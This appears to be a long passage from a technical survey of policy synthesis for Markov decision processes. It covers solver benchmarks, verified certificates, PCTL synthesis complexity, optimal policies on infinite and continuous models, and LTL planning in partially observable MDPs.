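| interval iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| optimistic value iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| policy iteration, exact arithmetic (Storm) | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| linear programming with Gurobi (Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| linear programming with SoPlex, exact arithmetic (Storm) | 10 | 0 | 70 |

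Linear programming has the best theoretical bound but does worst in this comparison, even with a good commercial solver. The comparison is somewhat rough, because the row for policy iteration includes an optimisation that solves the model piece by piece and the linear programming rows don't. But linear programming usually did worse even after tuning. Unsafe value iteration is the fastest method overall, but it gives a wrong answer on 6 to 9% of the instances. There may be a few more wrong answers, since only 71 of the 80 instances have a known correct result.

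Optimistic value iteration seems a sensible default, and Hartmanns and colleagues recommend it, but it isn't always the best choice. On a separate set of 200 models from a runtime monitoring application, value iteration does clearly worse than policy iteration and linear programming. These models contain many transitions back to the initial state, a structure that resembles the corridors, so the result is as one would expect.

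The benchmark covers only the fourth step of the procedure and some preprocessing. Its timings exclude MDP construction, and its tasks need no automaton. For a complicated LTL formula, translating it into an automaton may well matter more than the choice between these algorithms.

### Checking the answer

A proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't guarantee that an implementation of it is. In the same benchmark, mcsta's implementations of optimistic, sound and interval value iteration gave 2, 13 and 12 wrong results, respectively. The authors believe that bugs in the code for collapsing end components are at least partly responsible.

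The certificates described for reachability guard against such bugs, because anyone can check them against the Bellman equations. Chatterjee and colleagues extended Storm to produce these certificates and wrote a separate checker. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that the checker accepts only correct bounds, and used Isabelle to generate the executable program from the verified definitions. The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding errors can't affect its result. Only this small program has to be correct, even if the software that found the values is large and has bugs.

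Rounding makes certificates harder to produce. In exact arithmetic, every round of interval iteration gives valid bounds. With floating-point numbers, a value that should stay the same may come out slightly too high or too low, and the checker then rejects it. Chatterjee and colleagues use two remedies. The first rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The second moves each value only part of the way towards its update, which keeps the sequences strictly increasing or decreasing for longer but slows convergence.

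Either exact policy iteration or interval iteration with both remedies could certify 396 of 447 benchmark instances. With policy iteration, producing a certificate took at most about twice as long as an ordinary run, and with interval iteration it typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Then running the verified checker roughly doubled the total time. The checker usually takes less than 30 seconds for a model with a million states, and much of that is spent reading the file.

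The guarantee applies to the MDP that the checker receives, but the checker doesn't verify that Storm built this MDP correctly from the user's model description. For an LTL task, the MDP would be the product and the target would be U, so the checker wouldn't detect an error in the automaton or in the search for accepting end components. Chatterjee and colleagues leave certificates for ω-regular objectives to future work.

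## How does policy synthesis relate to model checking?

Model checking is a form of automatic verification in which a program explores a model of a system and decides whether it satisfies a formula. PRISM and Storm, which compute optimal policies, are model checkers, and much of the theory behind them comes from research on verifying concurrent programs. For a single LTL formula, verification and synthesis need the same computation. They become different problems when a formula can contain one probability bound inside another.

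### Every policy or some policy

Kwiatkowska and Parker define both problems for an MDP and a property, such as "φ holds with probability at least p". Verification means checking whether the property holds under every policy, while synthesis means finding one policy under which it holds. For the robot, the property "F b holds with probability at least 0.5" fails verification, because a robot that waits at home forever reaches B with probability 0. Synthesis is still possible, because going straight to B succeeds with probability 0.8.

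Both answers come from the extreme values of J(π, φ) over all policies π. Pmax(φ) denotes the optimal value J*(φ), as in model checking, and Pmin(φ) denotes the infimum.

| Property | True under every policy if | True under some policy if |
|---|---|---|
| φ has probability at least p | Pmin(φ) ≥ p | Pmax(φ) ≥ p |
| φ has probability at most p | Pmax(φ) ≤ p | Pmin(φ) ≤ p |

The table relies on some policy attaining each extreme, which always holds for LTL on a finite MDP. This also lets us replace "at least" and "at most" with strict bounds. If no policy attained Pmin(φ), every policy could satisfy φ with probability above p even though Pmin(φ) = p, and testing whether Pmin(φ) > p would wrongly reject a true claim.

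An algorithm for one of the two extremes is enough. Every run satisfies exactly one of φ and ¬φ, so J(π, φ) = 1 − J(π, ¬φ) for every policy π. Taking the supremum over policies gives

Pmax(φ) = sup_π (1 − J(π, ¬φ)) = 1 − inf_π J(π, ¬φ) = 1 − Pmin(¬φ)

A policy that maximises the probability of φ therefore minimises that of ¬φ. For example, going straight to B maximises the probability of F b and minimises that of G ¬b. Since ¬φ is also an LTL formula, there is always a finite-memory policy that maximises its probability and so minimises that of φ. To verify that φ has probability at least p under every policy, a model checker can translate ¬φ into an automaton, compute Pmax(¬φ) and check that it is at most 1 − p.

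### Who chooses the actions

In verification, the designer usually doesn't make the choices in the model. Forejt and colleagues say these choices can represent an environment whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which parallel processes take their steps, or details that the design leaves open. A policy is then one way of resolving all these choices, which is why some of the literature calls it an adversary.

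When a claim about all policies fails, the policy with the extreme value is a counterexample. A single bad run can refute a claim in ordinary model checking, but usually not in a probabilistic model. For example, a robot that heads straight for B may break down on the way, but this happens with probability 0.2, which is compatible with a bound of 0.5. The whole policy "wait forever" refutes the bound. In computer security, such a counterexample can be an attack. Kwiatkowska and Parker mention work that used model checking of MDPs to generate PIN-guessing attacks against hardware security modules. A thief would want to find such a policy, while the module's designer hopes that none exists.

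A model may let policies see more of the state than a real environment or controller could. In verification, where the environment chooses the actions, this is safe because it makes the adversary stronger than any real environment. A bound that holds in the model therefore still holds in reality, although the check may raise false alarms. In synthesis, where the controller chooses the actions, the problem is more serious because the best policy may be impossible to carry out. For example, a game show contestant's best policy in the model may depend on knowing where the car is, which a real contestant doesn't know.

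Some systems contain both kinds of choice. Suppose an operator can hold the robot at home indefinitely. Pmax(F b) = 0.8 is then the probability of reaching b if the operator cooperates, and Pmin(F b) = 0 is the probability if the robot doesn't try to reach b. Neither value measures what the robot can achieve on its own. Calculating that requires a stochastic game, in which the controller and the environment each have their own choices and the controller's policy has to work against every policy of the environment.

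### From worst-case schedulers to exported policies

The theory began with programs that run several processes in parallel, where processes can make random choices and a scheduler decides which one moves next. Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, gave conditions under which such a program reaches a goal with probability 1 under every fair schedule. Roughly, a schedule is fair if it runs every process infinitely often. The conditions depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

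For example, suppose that a failed trip leaves the robot at home, and that a fair scheduler must choose each of the robot's three actions infinitely often if the robot is at home infinitely often. The robot then keeps trying to reach B and succeeds with probability 1, whether each trip works with probability 0.8 or 0.01. Waiting forever is no longer a counterexample, because it isn't fair. In the original model, however, "always go to A" is still a counterexample. Under that policy the robot breaks down with probability 1, so it is at home only finitely often and the policy satisfies the fairness condition trivially.

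Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, asked whether a concurrent program satisfies a temporal formula with probability 1 under every scheduler. His general algorithm took triply exponential time. According to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, the paper also contained a shortcut to a doubly exponential algorithm, but Vardi later found an error in it. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, extended their method, which translates formulas into automata, to these programs. Singly exponential algorithms also existed for a restricted logic. That logic can express everything LTL can, but the known translations from LTL produce formulas whose size grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

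Courcoubetis and Yannakakis published a first version of their work in 1988, as *Verifying Temporal Properties of Finite State Probabilistic Programs*, and their 1995 paper gave a doubly exponential algorithm and a matching lower bound. To verify a program, they built an automaton that accepts the runs that violate the formula, then looked for a scheduler that gives those runs positive probability, which is a synthesis problem.

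An "almost" deterministic Büchi automaton, now called limit-deterministic, is enough to check whether the bad runs can have positive probability. The value of the resulting product may be too low, but it is never 0 when the true value is positive. The automaton makes finitely many guesses before it becomes deterministic, so there are countably many possible sequences of guesses. If the bad runs have positive probability, at least one of these sequences is therefore right with positive probability, and the controller can commit to it in advance.

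Tools long treated the policy as a by-product of verification, and *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking* still describes a robot's optimal policy in those words. In 2013, PRISM exported optimal policies only for maximum and minimum probabilities, as a plain text file, according to a proposal for a summer project to extend this feature (Proteek, 2013, *Markov decision process strategy/policy generation functionality for PRISM*). According to *Strategies*, a page in the current PRISM manual, users can now export a policy as a list of actions, step through it in a simulator, or export the model that remains once the policy has made all the choices. For an LTL formula, PRISM produces a finite-memory policy. Its state numbers refer to the product MDP rather than the user's own model, so the user may need to export the product as well.

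Volk and colleagues use the children's board game Orchard to show what one can do with such a policy. Four trees, each with a different fruit, carry four pieces each. The players roll a die. If it shows a fruit, they pick a piece of that fruit; if it shows a raven, the raven moves a step closer; and if it shows a basket, they pick a piece of any fruit they choose. They win if they pick everything before the raven arrives. The players make a decision only when they roll a basket, yet the model has about 22,500 states. Storm computes that the best policy wins with probability 0.63.

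A model checker can then apply this policy to the model, which gives a Markov chain (an MDP without choices), and check other properties of it. The winning policy picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, while a policy optimized only for picking the cherries in time achieves 0.91. Expected values work the same way as probabilities. Whatever the players choose, a game lasts between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds on average. The upper figure is both a bound that holds for every policy and the longest average game that players can achieve.

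A policy that someone has to install or trust should also be readable, which a verification result doesn't need to be. Volk and colleagues first obtained a decision tree with 15 layers for Orchard. The tree was this large partly because Storm chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions, and arbitrary choices are hard to summarise. They then added conditions that compare the numbers of fruit left, and searched for a policy that a small tree can represent. The resulting policy is roughly to take the fruit with the most pieces left.

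### When one probability bound contains another

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), introduced by Hansson and Jonsson, includes probability bounds in its formulas. The formula P≥p[F Φ] holds in a state if the probability of eventually reaching a state where Φ holds is at least p, and Φ may itself contain such bounds. PCTL also allows X, U and G inside the brackets, and other comparisons such as > or =. In a Markov chain the probabilities are fixed, so every formula has a definite meaning. In an MDP they depend on the policy, and whether a formula holds can depend on when we choose that policy.

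PCTL model checking quantifies over policies separately for each probability bound in a formula. Usually a bound must hold under every policy, but one can also ask whether it holds under some policy. The algorithm starts with the innermost bound, gives the states where it holds a new label, and treats that label as an atomic proposition when evaluating the next bound. Each bound needs at most one reachability computation, so the check takes polynomial time.

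Synthesis has to fix one policy first and then evaluate the whole formula in the Markov chain that this policy produces. Consider the task

P=1[G (¬broken ∧ P>0[F b])]

which requires that the robot never breaks down and always has some chance of reaching B. If each operator may choose its own policy, the formula holds at home. Some policy reaches B with positive probability, so the inner bound holds there, and another policy stays at home forever without breaking down. But no single policy carries out the task. A policy with any chance of reaching B must sometimes set out for B, and it then breaks down with positive probability.

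The version that quantifies over every policy can make the opposite error and reject a formula that every policy satisfies. Suppose the robot can't wait and has to leave for A or B at once. Every policy then satisfies P>0[X a] ∨ P>0[X b], because it sets out for at least one of them with positive probability. Model checking rejects the formula because it evaluates each half separately, and the first half fails for a policy that goes to B while the second fails for one that goes to A.

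Neither problem arises for the objective "φ has probability at least p" with φ in LTL, because its only probability bound is on the outside. Kwiatkowska and Parker therefore leave nested bounds out of their account of synthesis.

### The cost of fixing one policy

The inside-out algorithm fails for synthesis because a state no longer has a fixed set of true formulas. Whether P>0[F b] holds at home depends on what the policy will do next, and that may depend on the whole history. Synthesis can also require a randomised policy. To satisfy P>0[X a] ∧ P>0[X b], the robot must choose at random where to go from home, since a deterministic policy sets out for only one place. For LTL, by contrast, randomising never raises the optimal value.

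Baier, Größer and colleagues (2004), in *Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, studied how the type of policy affects PCTL synthesis. If the policy must be memoryless and deterministic, the problem is NP-complete. An algorithm can guess one action per state and check the resulting Markov chain in polynomial time. For memoryless policies that may randomise, Kučera and Stražovský, in *Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial space. Such a policy may need irrational probabilities. For example, a PCTL formula can require three of the policy's probabilities to have pairwise products of exactly 1/2, which makes each of them 1/√2.

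No algorithm can decide whether an MDP has a policy that satisfies a given PCTL formula if policies may use unrestricted memory. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues proved this in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (2006) using two-counter machines. These are finite programs that can carry out any computation with two unbounded counters, which they can increase, decrease and test for zero. In the proof's MDP, a policy writes out the successive configurations of such a machine, and the PCTL formula is true only if each configuration follows from the one before.

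The hard part is to check the counters. In the basic construction, a policy encodes two numbers I and J by how often it makes certain choices, and the probability of reaching a certain set of states works out as

1/2 + 2^−(I+4) − 2^−(J+4)

This is 1/2 exactly when I = J, so the bound "= 1/2" tests whether two counter values are equal. The threshold could be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

The problem is much harder than the halting problem: it would remain unsolvable even with a device that decides whether any program halts. Restricting the search to finite-memory policies helps only a little. An algorithm can try these policies one by one until it finds one that works, but if none does, the search never ends.

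Qualitative PCTL allows only the thresholds 0 and 1, so it cannot express this equality test. *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes with Qualitative Branching Time* (Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera, 2008) showed that synthesis is decidable for this logic. The paper also treated qualitative PECTL*, a richer logic in which a Büchi automaton can replace the temporal operators.

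| Formulas | Policies allowed | Does a suitable policy exist? |
|---|---|---|
| PCTL | memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete |
| PCTL | memoryless | in PSPACE |
| PCTL | finite-memory | undecidable |
| PCTL | all | undecidable |
| qualitative PCTL | all | EXPTIME-complete |
| qualitative PECTL* | all | 2EXPTIME-complete |

For qualitative PECTL*, synthesis still takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. The negation of a qualitative PECTL* formula is also a qualitative PECTL* formula, so deciding whether a whole formula holds under every policy is as hard as deciding whether it holds under some policy.

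Even qualitative objectives can require infinite memory. In an example from the 2006 paper, the controller repeatedly chooses between a risky and a safe move. Either move succeeds with probability 3/4, but a failed risky move stops the process for good, while a failed safe move has no such effect. The objective is

P>0[G (¬stop ∧ P>0[F stop])]

so the process must have a positive probability of running forever while stopping always remains possible. A finite-memory policy can't achieve this. If it keeps returning to the risky move, the process stops with probability 1, and if it gives up the risky move for good, stopping becomes impossible. A policy with a counter can. It counts successes minus failures and takes the risky move only when the count is 0. Successes are three times as likely as failures, so the count tends to grow, but a long enough series of failures can always bring it back.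 The process stops with probability 1/3 and otherwise runs forever.

Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera proved that one counter is always enough for qualitative objectives. Their method splits the objective into parts that finite-memory policies can achieve, and rotates among those policies. In their main example, a controller repeatedly chooses which of two conditions, a or b, to put at risk. Whenever a holds, there must be a positive chance that it will hold forever, and the same goes for b. The controller alternates between protecting a and protecting b, switching each time its counter reaches 0. Because the counter tends to grow, there is always a positive chance that the current phase never ends. There is also always a chance that the counter reaches 0 and the controller switches to protecting the other condition.

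For some objectives, the policy's randomization probabilities must also depend on the counter. In another example, the controller must have a positive chance of leaving at every visit to a certain state, and also a positive chance of never leaving. If the chance of leaving at each visit stays above some fixed positive number, the controller eventually leaves with probability 1, so that chance has to shrink. With chances of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the probability of never leaving is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/16)(1 − 1/64)…, or about 0.69.

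## When does no optimal policy exist?

The proofs that optimal policies exist rely on the MDP having finitely many states. Suppose instead that there is a state for every number 0, 1, 2, …. In state i, the controller can advance to state i + 1 or gamble, which wins with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ and otherwise loses for good. The task is F win.

A policy that advances to state 10 and gambles there wins with probability 0.999, and waiting until state 20 raises this to 0.999999. The optimal value is therefore 1, but no policy attains it, because the controller must gamble to win and every gamble may lose. The two-state model whose payoff rewarded waiting had the same problem, but here the objective is ordinary reachability. *How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) gives a version without tiny probabilities, in which every chance event is a fair coin toss. The controller climbs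 a ladder, and the higher it climbs before turning off, the better its chance of reaching the target.

The existence proof for reachability fails here because it requires a fixed δ > 0 such that every non-maximising action falls short of the state's value by at least δ. Every numbered state has value 1, and advancing is the only maximising action. Gambling in state i falls short by 2⁻ⁱ, so no single δ works for all states. If the ladder ended at state n, the best policy would be to advance to n and gamble there.

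### Limits of policies

Each state in this example has only two actions. For some objectives, this guarantees that an optimal policy exists, however many states there are.

Let π₁, π₂, π₃, … be policies whose values tend to J*. Because there are countably many histories and each offers finitely many actions, some subsequence has probabilities πₙ(h)(a) that converge for every history h and action a. To find it, we choose a subsequence that converges at the first history, then a subsequence of that one that converges at the second, and so on, and take the diagonal. The limits define a new policy π. In topological terms, the space of policies is compact. The probability of each finite history also converges, because it is a product of finitely many factors.

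If the value of π is the limit of the values of the πₙ, then π is optimal. Its value equals this limit when satisfaction depends continuously on the run, meaning that for every run and every ε > 0, some finite prefix determines the degree of satisfaction to within ε. Formulas with a deadline on every operator have this property.

The value J of a safety objective is upper semicontinuous, which means it may jump up at a limit of policies but never down. Suppose policies πₙ converge to π and their values J(πₙ) converge to the optimal value J*. Let Sₖ(π) be the probability that π stays safe for k steps. This probability depends only on finite histories, so Sₖ(π) is the limit of Sₖ(πₙ). Staying safe for k steps is at least as likely as staying safe forever, so Sₖ(πₙ) ≥ J(πₙ), and taking the limit over n gives Sₖ(π) ≥ J*. Letting k grow gives J(π) ≥ J*, so π is optimal.

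Reachability is only lower semicontinuous, so its value may drop at the limit of a sequence of policies. In the advance-or-gamble model, let πₙ be "advance to state n, then gamble". The values of these policies tend to 1, but their limit is "advance forever", which has value 0. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stochastic Reachability Games on Countably Infinite Graphs* that a reachability objective is, in topological terms, an open set of runs. Safety is the dual of reachability.

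The same jump occurs on finite models, for example when the robot puts off its trip to B for longer and longer. It does not rule out an optimal policy there, because some memoryless policy is optimal and does not have to be obtained as a limit.

With finitely many actions per state, safety even has a memoryless deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. The earlier proof for minimising reachability carries over because it requires only that a minimising action exists, not that there are finitely many states. With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal policy. In an example from *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, one state offers an action for every i = 1, 2, 3, …. Action i leads to a bad state with probability 2⁻ⁱ and otherwise returns to the same choice. For any n, a controller that picks actions n + 1, n + 2, … in turn fails with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the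 value is 1. But every action carries some risk, so no policy is safe with probability 1. A controller with finite memory fails with probability 1, because its risk in each round is at least some fixed positive amount.

### Memory on countable models

Even when no optimal policy exists, ε-optimal policies do, and they may be simple. In the advance-or-gamble model, the policy "gamble as soon as 2⁻ⁱ ≤ ε" is memoryless, deterministic and ε-optimal from every numbered state. Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that every countable MDP with a reachability objective has, for each ε > 0, a memoryless deterministic policy that is ε-optimal from every state.

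For a fixed start state and finitely many possible successors per state, there is a short proof that some memoryless policy comes within ε of the optimal value. Some policy comes within ε/2 of the optimal value, and it achieves all but another ε/2 of it within some number n of steps. Only finitely many states are reachable in n steps, and on that finite part there is an optimal memoryless policy. To get one policy that works for all start states, Ornstein went through the states one by one. For each, he took a very good memoryless policy and fixed its choices only in the states where it does well, so that no state loses much of its value.

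For some objectives, even a near-optimal policy can need infinite memory. Suppose that a winning gamble now returns the controller to state 0, a loss is still final, and the task is to win infinitely often. A controller that gambles in state m + 1 in the first round, m + 2 in the second and so on has probability at most 2⁻ᵐ of ever losing. So the value is again 1, and no policy attains it. Every finite-memory policy has value 0, because at each return to state 0 it is in one of finitely many memory states, and from each of them it has a fixed positive chance of losing or never gambling again.

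A clock that counts the steps taken so far is enough for this model. At step t, the controller gambles only if the risk is below 1/(t + m)². Each advance halves the risk, while this limit shrinks much more slowly, so the controller never waits forever. The risks add up to less than 1/(m − 1). A policy that uses only the current state and a clock is called a Markov policy. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022), in *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, use the same probabilities in a model they call Odysseus's dilemma, after the choice between Scylla and Charybdis.

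To visit a set of states infinitely often, near-optimal policies need exactly a clock and one extra bit in general, as Kiefer, Mayr, Shirmohammadi and Totzke showed in 2019. T. P. Hill had proved in 1979 that a clock is enough if only finitely many states involve a choice, but the general case stayed open until the 2019 result. Mayr (2019) recounts this history in *Lab Lunch*, the abstract of a talk. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, then determined how much memory is needed for all parity objectives. In the table, "clock*" means that a clock is enough in general and that no memory is needed if every state has finitely many possible successors.

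| Objective | Memory for ε-optimal policies | Memory for optimal policies, where they exist |
|---|---|---|
| reach a target | none | none |
| avoid bad states | clock* | none |
| visit good states infinitely often | clock and one bit | none |
| visit bad states only finitely often | clock* | clock* |
| good states infinitely often or bad states only finitely often | clock and one bit | clock* |
| good states infinitely often and bad states only finitely often | clock and one bit | clock and one bit |
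| any parity objective | clock and one bit | clock and one bit |

All these policies can be deterministic. In the third row, near-optimal policies need more memory than optimal ones because the two columns cover different models. Where an optimal policy exists, the controller doesn't have to spread a limited amount of risk over infinitely many rounds. For each objective, either policies need no memory or there are models on which every finite-memory policy has value 0.

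The extra bit keeps the policy from restarting tasks it has finished. Suppose the state includes the clock, so that no run visits the same state twice, and the states are divided into zones at growing distances from the start. The policy's task in each zone is to visit a good state there. A run may drift back from zone 5 into zone 4. Without the bit, the policy would then restart zone 4's task, perhaps many times, and lower its chances of success in later zones. The bit records whether the current task is done. Its two values swap meanings between odd and even zones, so the same value means "finished with zone 4" and "working on zone 5", and the policy continues with zone 5's task even if the run drifts back into zone 4.

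When a parity condition has several even numbers, Kiefer and colleagues give each one its own region of the state space. Once a run has entered the core of a region, it stays in that region with high probability, so the policy can use the run's location, instead of extra bits of memory, to determine which even number to aim for.

When the objective is to visit bad states only finitely often, always maximising the chance of never seeing another bad state can be suboptimal. In a model similar to one by Kiefer and colleagues, an attempt to escape to permanent safety from state i succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁱ, and a failed attempt leads through a bad state to state i + 1. The controller can also return to state 1, again through a bad state. To maximise its chance of never seeing another bad state, it should always attempt to escape. But its chance of success halves with each failure, so it escapes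 with a probability of only about 0.71. A controller that returns to state 1 after each failure has a 1/2 chance on every attempt and escapes with probability 1.

When every state has finitely many successors and the task is achievable with probability 1, a memoryless policy can both reach safer states and play safely from them. A state's safety level is the best chance of avoiding bad states forever from that state. Where the safety level is at least 1/3, the policy chooses the safest action. Elsewhere, it heads for states with a safety level of at least 2/3. From such a state, the safety level stays above 1/3 forever with probability at least (2/3 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1/2, so the policy almost surely has to return to these states only finitely many times.

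The results extend to LTL through the product construction, since the product of a countable MDP and a finite deterministic automaton is still countable. For every LTL formula and every ε > 0, there is an ε-optimal policy that uses a clock, one bit and the automaton's state, but there may be no algorithm for finding it. Etessami notes that no algorithm can compute any non-trivial approximation of the probability that a probabilistic Turing machine halts, and such a machine is a countable model without any choices. Algorithms exist only for restricted families, such as models whose infinite part is a single counter, which can represent the length of a queue.

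### Continuous state spaces

Positions, temperatures and energy levels are real numbers, so many models in control engineering have uncountably many states. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two towns that share a nuclear power plant. Each town also has a wind farm and an energy store. The state is the amount of energy stored in each town, and each day the controller sets the plant's output and divides it between the towns. Wind, demand and the plant's actual production are random.

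The first difficulty is that some policies have no defined value. If a policy picks actions irregularly enough, the integral over states that gives its probability of reaching a target may not exist. Tkachev and colleagues therefore allow only universally measurable policies, for which these integrals exist. They also put a condition on the set of available state–action pairs to guarantee that there is at least one such policy.

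With uncountably many actions, an optimal policy can also fail to exist even in a one-step problem. If the controller chooses a number u with 0 ≤ u < 1 and then wins with probability u, the supremum of the winning probability is 1, but no choice attains it. If u = 1 is also allowed, choosing it is optimal. Tkachev and colleagues call a model continuous if its action space is compact, the set of available state–action pairs is closed, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action. These conditions serve roughly the same purpose as requiring finitely many actions in countable models.

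For a wide class of ω-regular objectives, Tkachev and colleagues reduce the synthesis problem to reaching a set of states either once or infinitely often, by running an automaton alongside the process much as for finite MDPs. In a finite MDP, the search for accepting end components then turns repeated reachability into reachability. That step is unavailable here because it relies on a run visiting some states infinitely often, and a run through uncountably many states may never visit the same one twice. Tkachev and colleagues treat reachability thoroughly by rewriting it as a total cost to which dynamic programming applies. For repeated reachability, they give only a first characterisation and a solution method for systems with certain stability properties.

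Ornstein's theorem also weakens on uncountable models. According to *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, some of these models have no single memoryless policy that is ε-optimal for reachability from every state. If optimal policies exist, though, one memoryless policy can still be optimal from every state.

### Finite models with more complicated objectives

On a finite MDP, whether an optimal policy exists depends on the objective. ω-regular objectives always have one, and Gimbert found a condition that covers many others. He considers payoffs that assign a number to every infinite sequence of labels, and uses two properties:

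- A payoff is prefix-independent if adding or removing a finite prefix never changes it.
- It is submixing if shuffling two sequences together, by alternating finite pieces of each, never gives a higher payoff than the better of the two.

Gimbert's theorem is that if a payoff has both properties, every finite MDP with that payoff has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. The proof is by induction on the number of actions. Intuitively, a policy that switches between two actions in a state produces a shuffle of two kinds of run. Submixing means the shuffle is no better than the better kind, so the controller can do without one of the actions.

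The long-run average of a sequence of rewards is submixing, because the average of a shuffle is a weighted average of the averages of the two shuffled sequences. Parity objectives are submixing too, as are the highest and the lowest reward that occur infinitely often. GF a ∧ GF b is not submixing, since a sequence with only a's and a sequence with only b's both violate it, but their shuffle satisfies it. This is the task for which the robot needed an extra bit to alternate between A and B.

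New submixing payoffs can come from old ones. For example, a weighted sum of the highest and lowest recurring rewards is submixing. So is the objective "the long-run average is at least 0", which no finite automaton can recognise in general. The theorem applies to thresholds like this one because increasing functions preserve both of the properties it needs. Gimbert gives a 'shortcut' argument, that a policy that is optimal for a payoff stays optimal after any increasing function is applied to it, but this isn't true when outcomes are random. A policy that earns 0.4 for certain has a lower expected payoff than one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, but a better chance of earning at least 0.3.

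The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Discounted sums of rewards aren't prefix-independent, and they have memoryless optimal policies all the same.

If a yes-or-no objective on a finite MDP is prefix-independent, an optimal policy exists even if the objective is not submixing. The proof uses Lévy's zero–one law, which Kiefer and colleagues also use throughout. By this law, as a run unfolds, its probability of success given the history so far almost surely tends to 1 if the run succeeds and to 0 if it fails.

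Let W be the set of states with value 1. On a successful run, the probability of success tends to 1, so the values of the states it visits also tend to 1. A finite MDP has only finitely many values, so the run must enter W. So no policy succeeds with a higher probability than the maximum probability of reaching W, which some memoryless policy attains.

It remains to show that the controller can succeed with probability 1 from W. Any action that might leave W lowers the value by at least some fixed amount, again because there are finitely many states. A policy with a success probability close enough to 1 therefore rarely takes such an action, and replacing these actions lowers its success probability only slightly. So from every state in W there is a policy that never leaves W and succeeds with probability at least 3/4. The controller follows this policy until the policy's probability of success,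 given the history, drops below 1/2, and then switches to the policy for the current state. Each attempt ends this way with probability at most 1/2, since otherwise the policy's overall probability of success would be below 3/4. With probability 1, some attempt therefore never ends. By Lévy's zero-one law that attempt succeeds, and by prefix-independence the earlier attempts don't matter.

The resulting policy may need infinite memory. Suppose the robot's trips never fail, and it must visit A infinitely often with waits between visits that grow without bound. Waiting n steps before the nth trip achieves this. A finite-memory policy that keeps visiting A almost surely repeats some waiting time infinitely often, so every finite-memory policy has value 0.

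When a payoff can take infinitely many values, prefix-independence does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose a controller chooses an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. The payoff is 1 − 1/k if the sequence eventually repeats with shortest period k, and 0 if it never becomes periodic. This payoff doesn't depend on any finite prefix, and its supremum is 1, but every sequence has a payoff below 1.

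### Hidden states

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the controller sees an observation instead of the state, and its policy can depend only on past actions and observations. Even a finite POMDP with a reachability objective may have no optimal policy.

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. At each step, the controller can ask for a hint, which names the correct door with probability 2/3, or open a door, which ends the game. Each hint for the left door doubles the odds that the prize is there, and each hint for the right door halves them. If one door leads by k hints, opening it fails with probability 1/(2ᵏ + 1). With probability 1, one of the doors eventually gains a lead of 10, and a controller that waits for this wins with probability 0.999. It can raise this probability as close to 1 as it likes by waiting for a longer lead, so it can win limit-surely.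 But any finite list of hints is possible wherever the prize is, so no policy wins almost surely, that is, with probability 1.

This is the advance-or-gamble model again, with the lead k in place of the state's number. In general, a controller can summarise its observations in a belief, a probability distribution over the states that it updates by Bayes' rule. A POMDP is then an ordinary MDP with infinitely many states, which are the beliefs. The compactness argument still works because there are countably many observation histories and finitely many actions, so safety objectives have optimal policies on finite POMDPs too.

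Computing good policies is harder than showing that they exist. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* lists the main obstacles. No algorithm can find optimal policies for POMDPs in general, even for reachability. For the objective of visiting some states infinitely often, Baier, Bertrand and Größer showed in 2008 that no algorithm can decide whether some policy succeeds with positive probability. An algorithm can decide whether some policy succeeds with probability 1, because that depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each is, and the number of sets of possible states is finite, though exponential.

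*Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, published in May 2026, builds a planner on this one decidable question. The planner forms the product of the POMDP with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton for the LTL formula, then looks for winning supports. A winning support is a set of product states such that a single policy succeeds with probability 1 from every state in the set. If the controller's belief gives a winning support a total probability of 0.73, switching to that support's policy satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.73.

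The planner can't add up the probabilities of different winning supports, because they may require different actions. Suppose one state requires action c, which leads to a dead end in another state. Each state may be winning on its own, but a controller that can't tell them apart has no policy that wins from both. The planner therefore uses only the most probable winning support. An earlier method counted both states as winning. In a small test model, it reported a success probability of 1 for a policy whose actual success probability was 0, while the new planner found a policy with a guaranteed success probability of 0.8.

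The planner searches for actions that lead to beliefs with a high guaranteed probability of success. In one example, the best winning support initially has probability 0.1, but one more action raises this to 0.73. The algorithm is "anytime" because the controller can stop searching whenever it has reached a belief containing a winning support and follow that support's policy. This gives a lower bound on the probability of success but no upper bound, so the controller can't determine how much better another policy would do. The planner also approximates beliefs by random samples, so the probability of a winning support is an estimate, even though the support is exact.

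The automaton can also lower the optimal value when labels are hidden, although *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* states that the product has the same optimal value as the original problem. Suppose an unseen coin toss decides whether a or b holds forever, and the formula is FG a ∨ FG b. Every run satisfies the formula. But if the automaton has to commit to a or b when it jumps to its deterministic part, a controller that can't see the coin chooses correctly only half the time, so the product has value 1/2. The product's value is still a lower bound on the original value, because every accepting run satisfies the formula.

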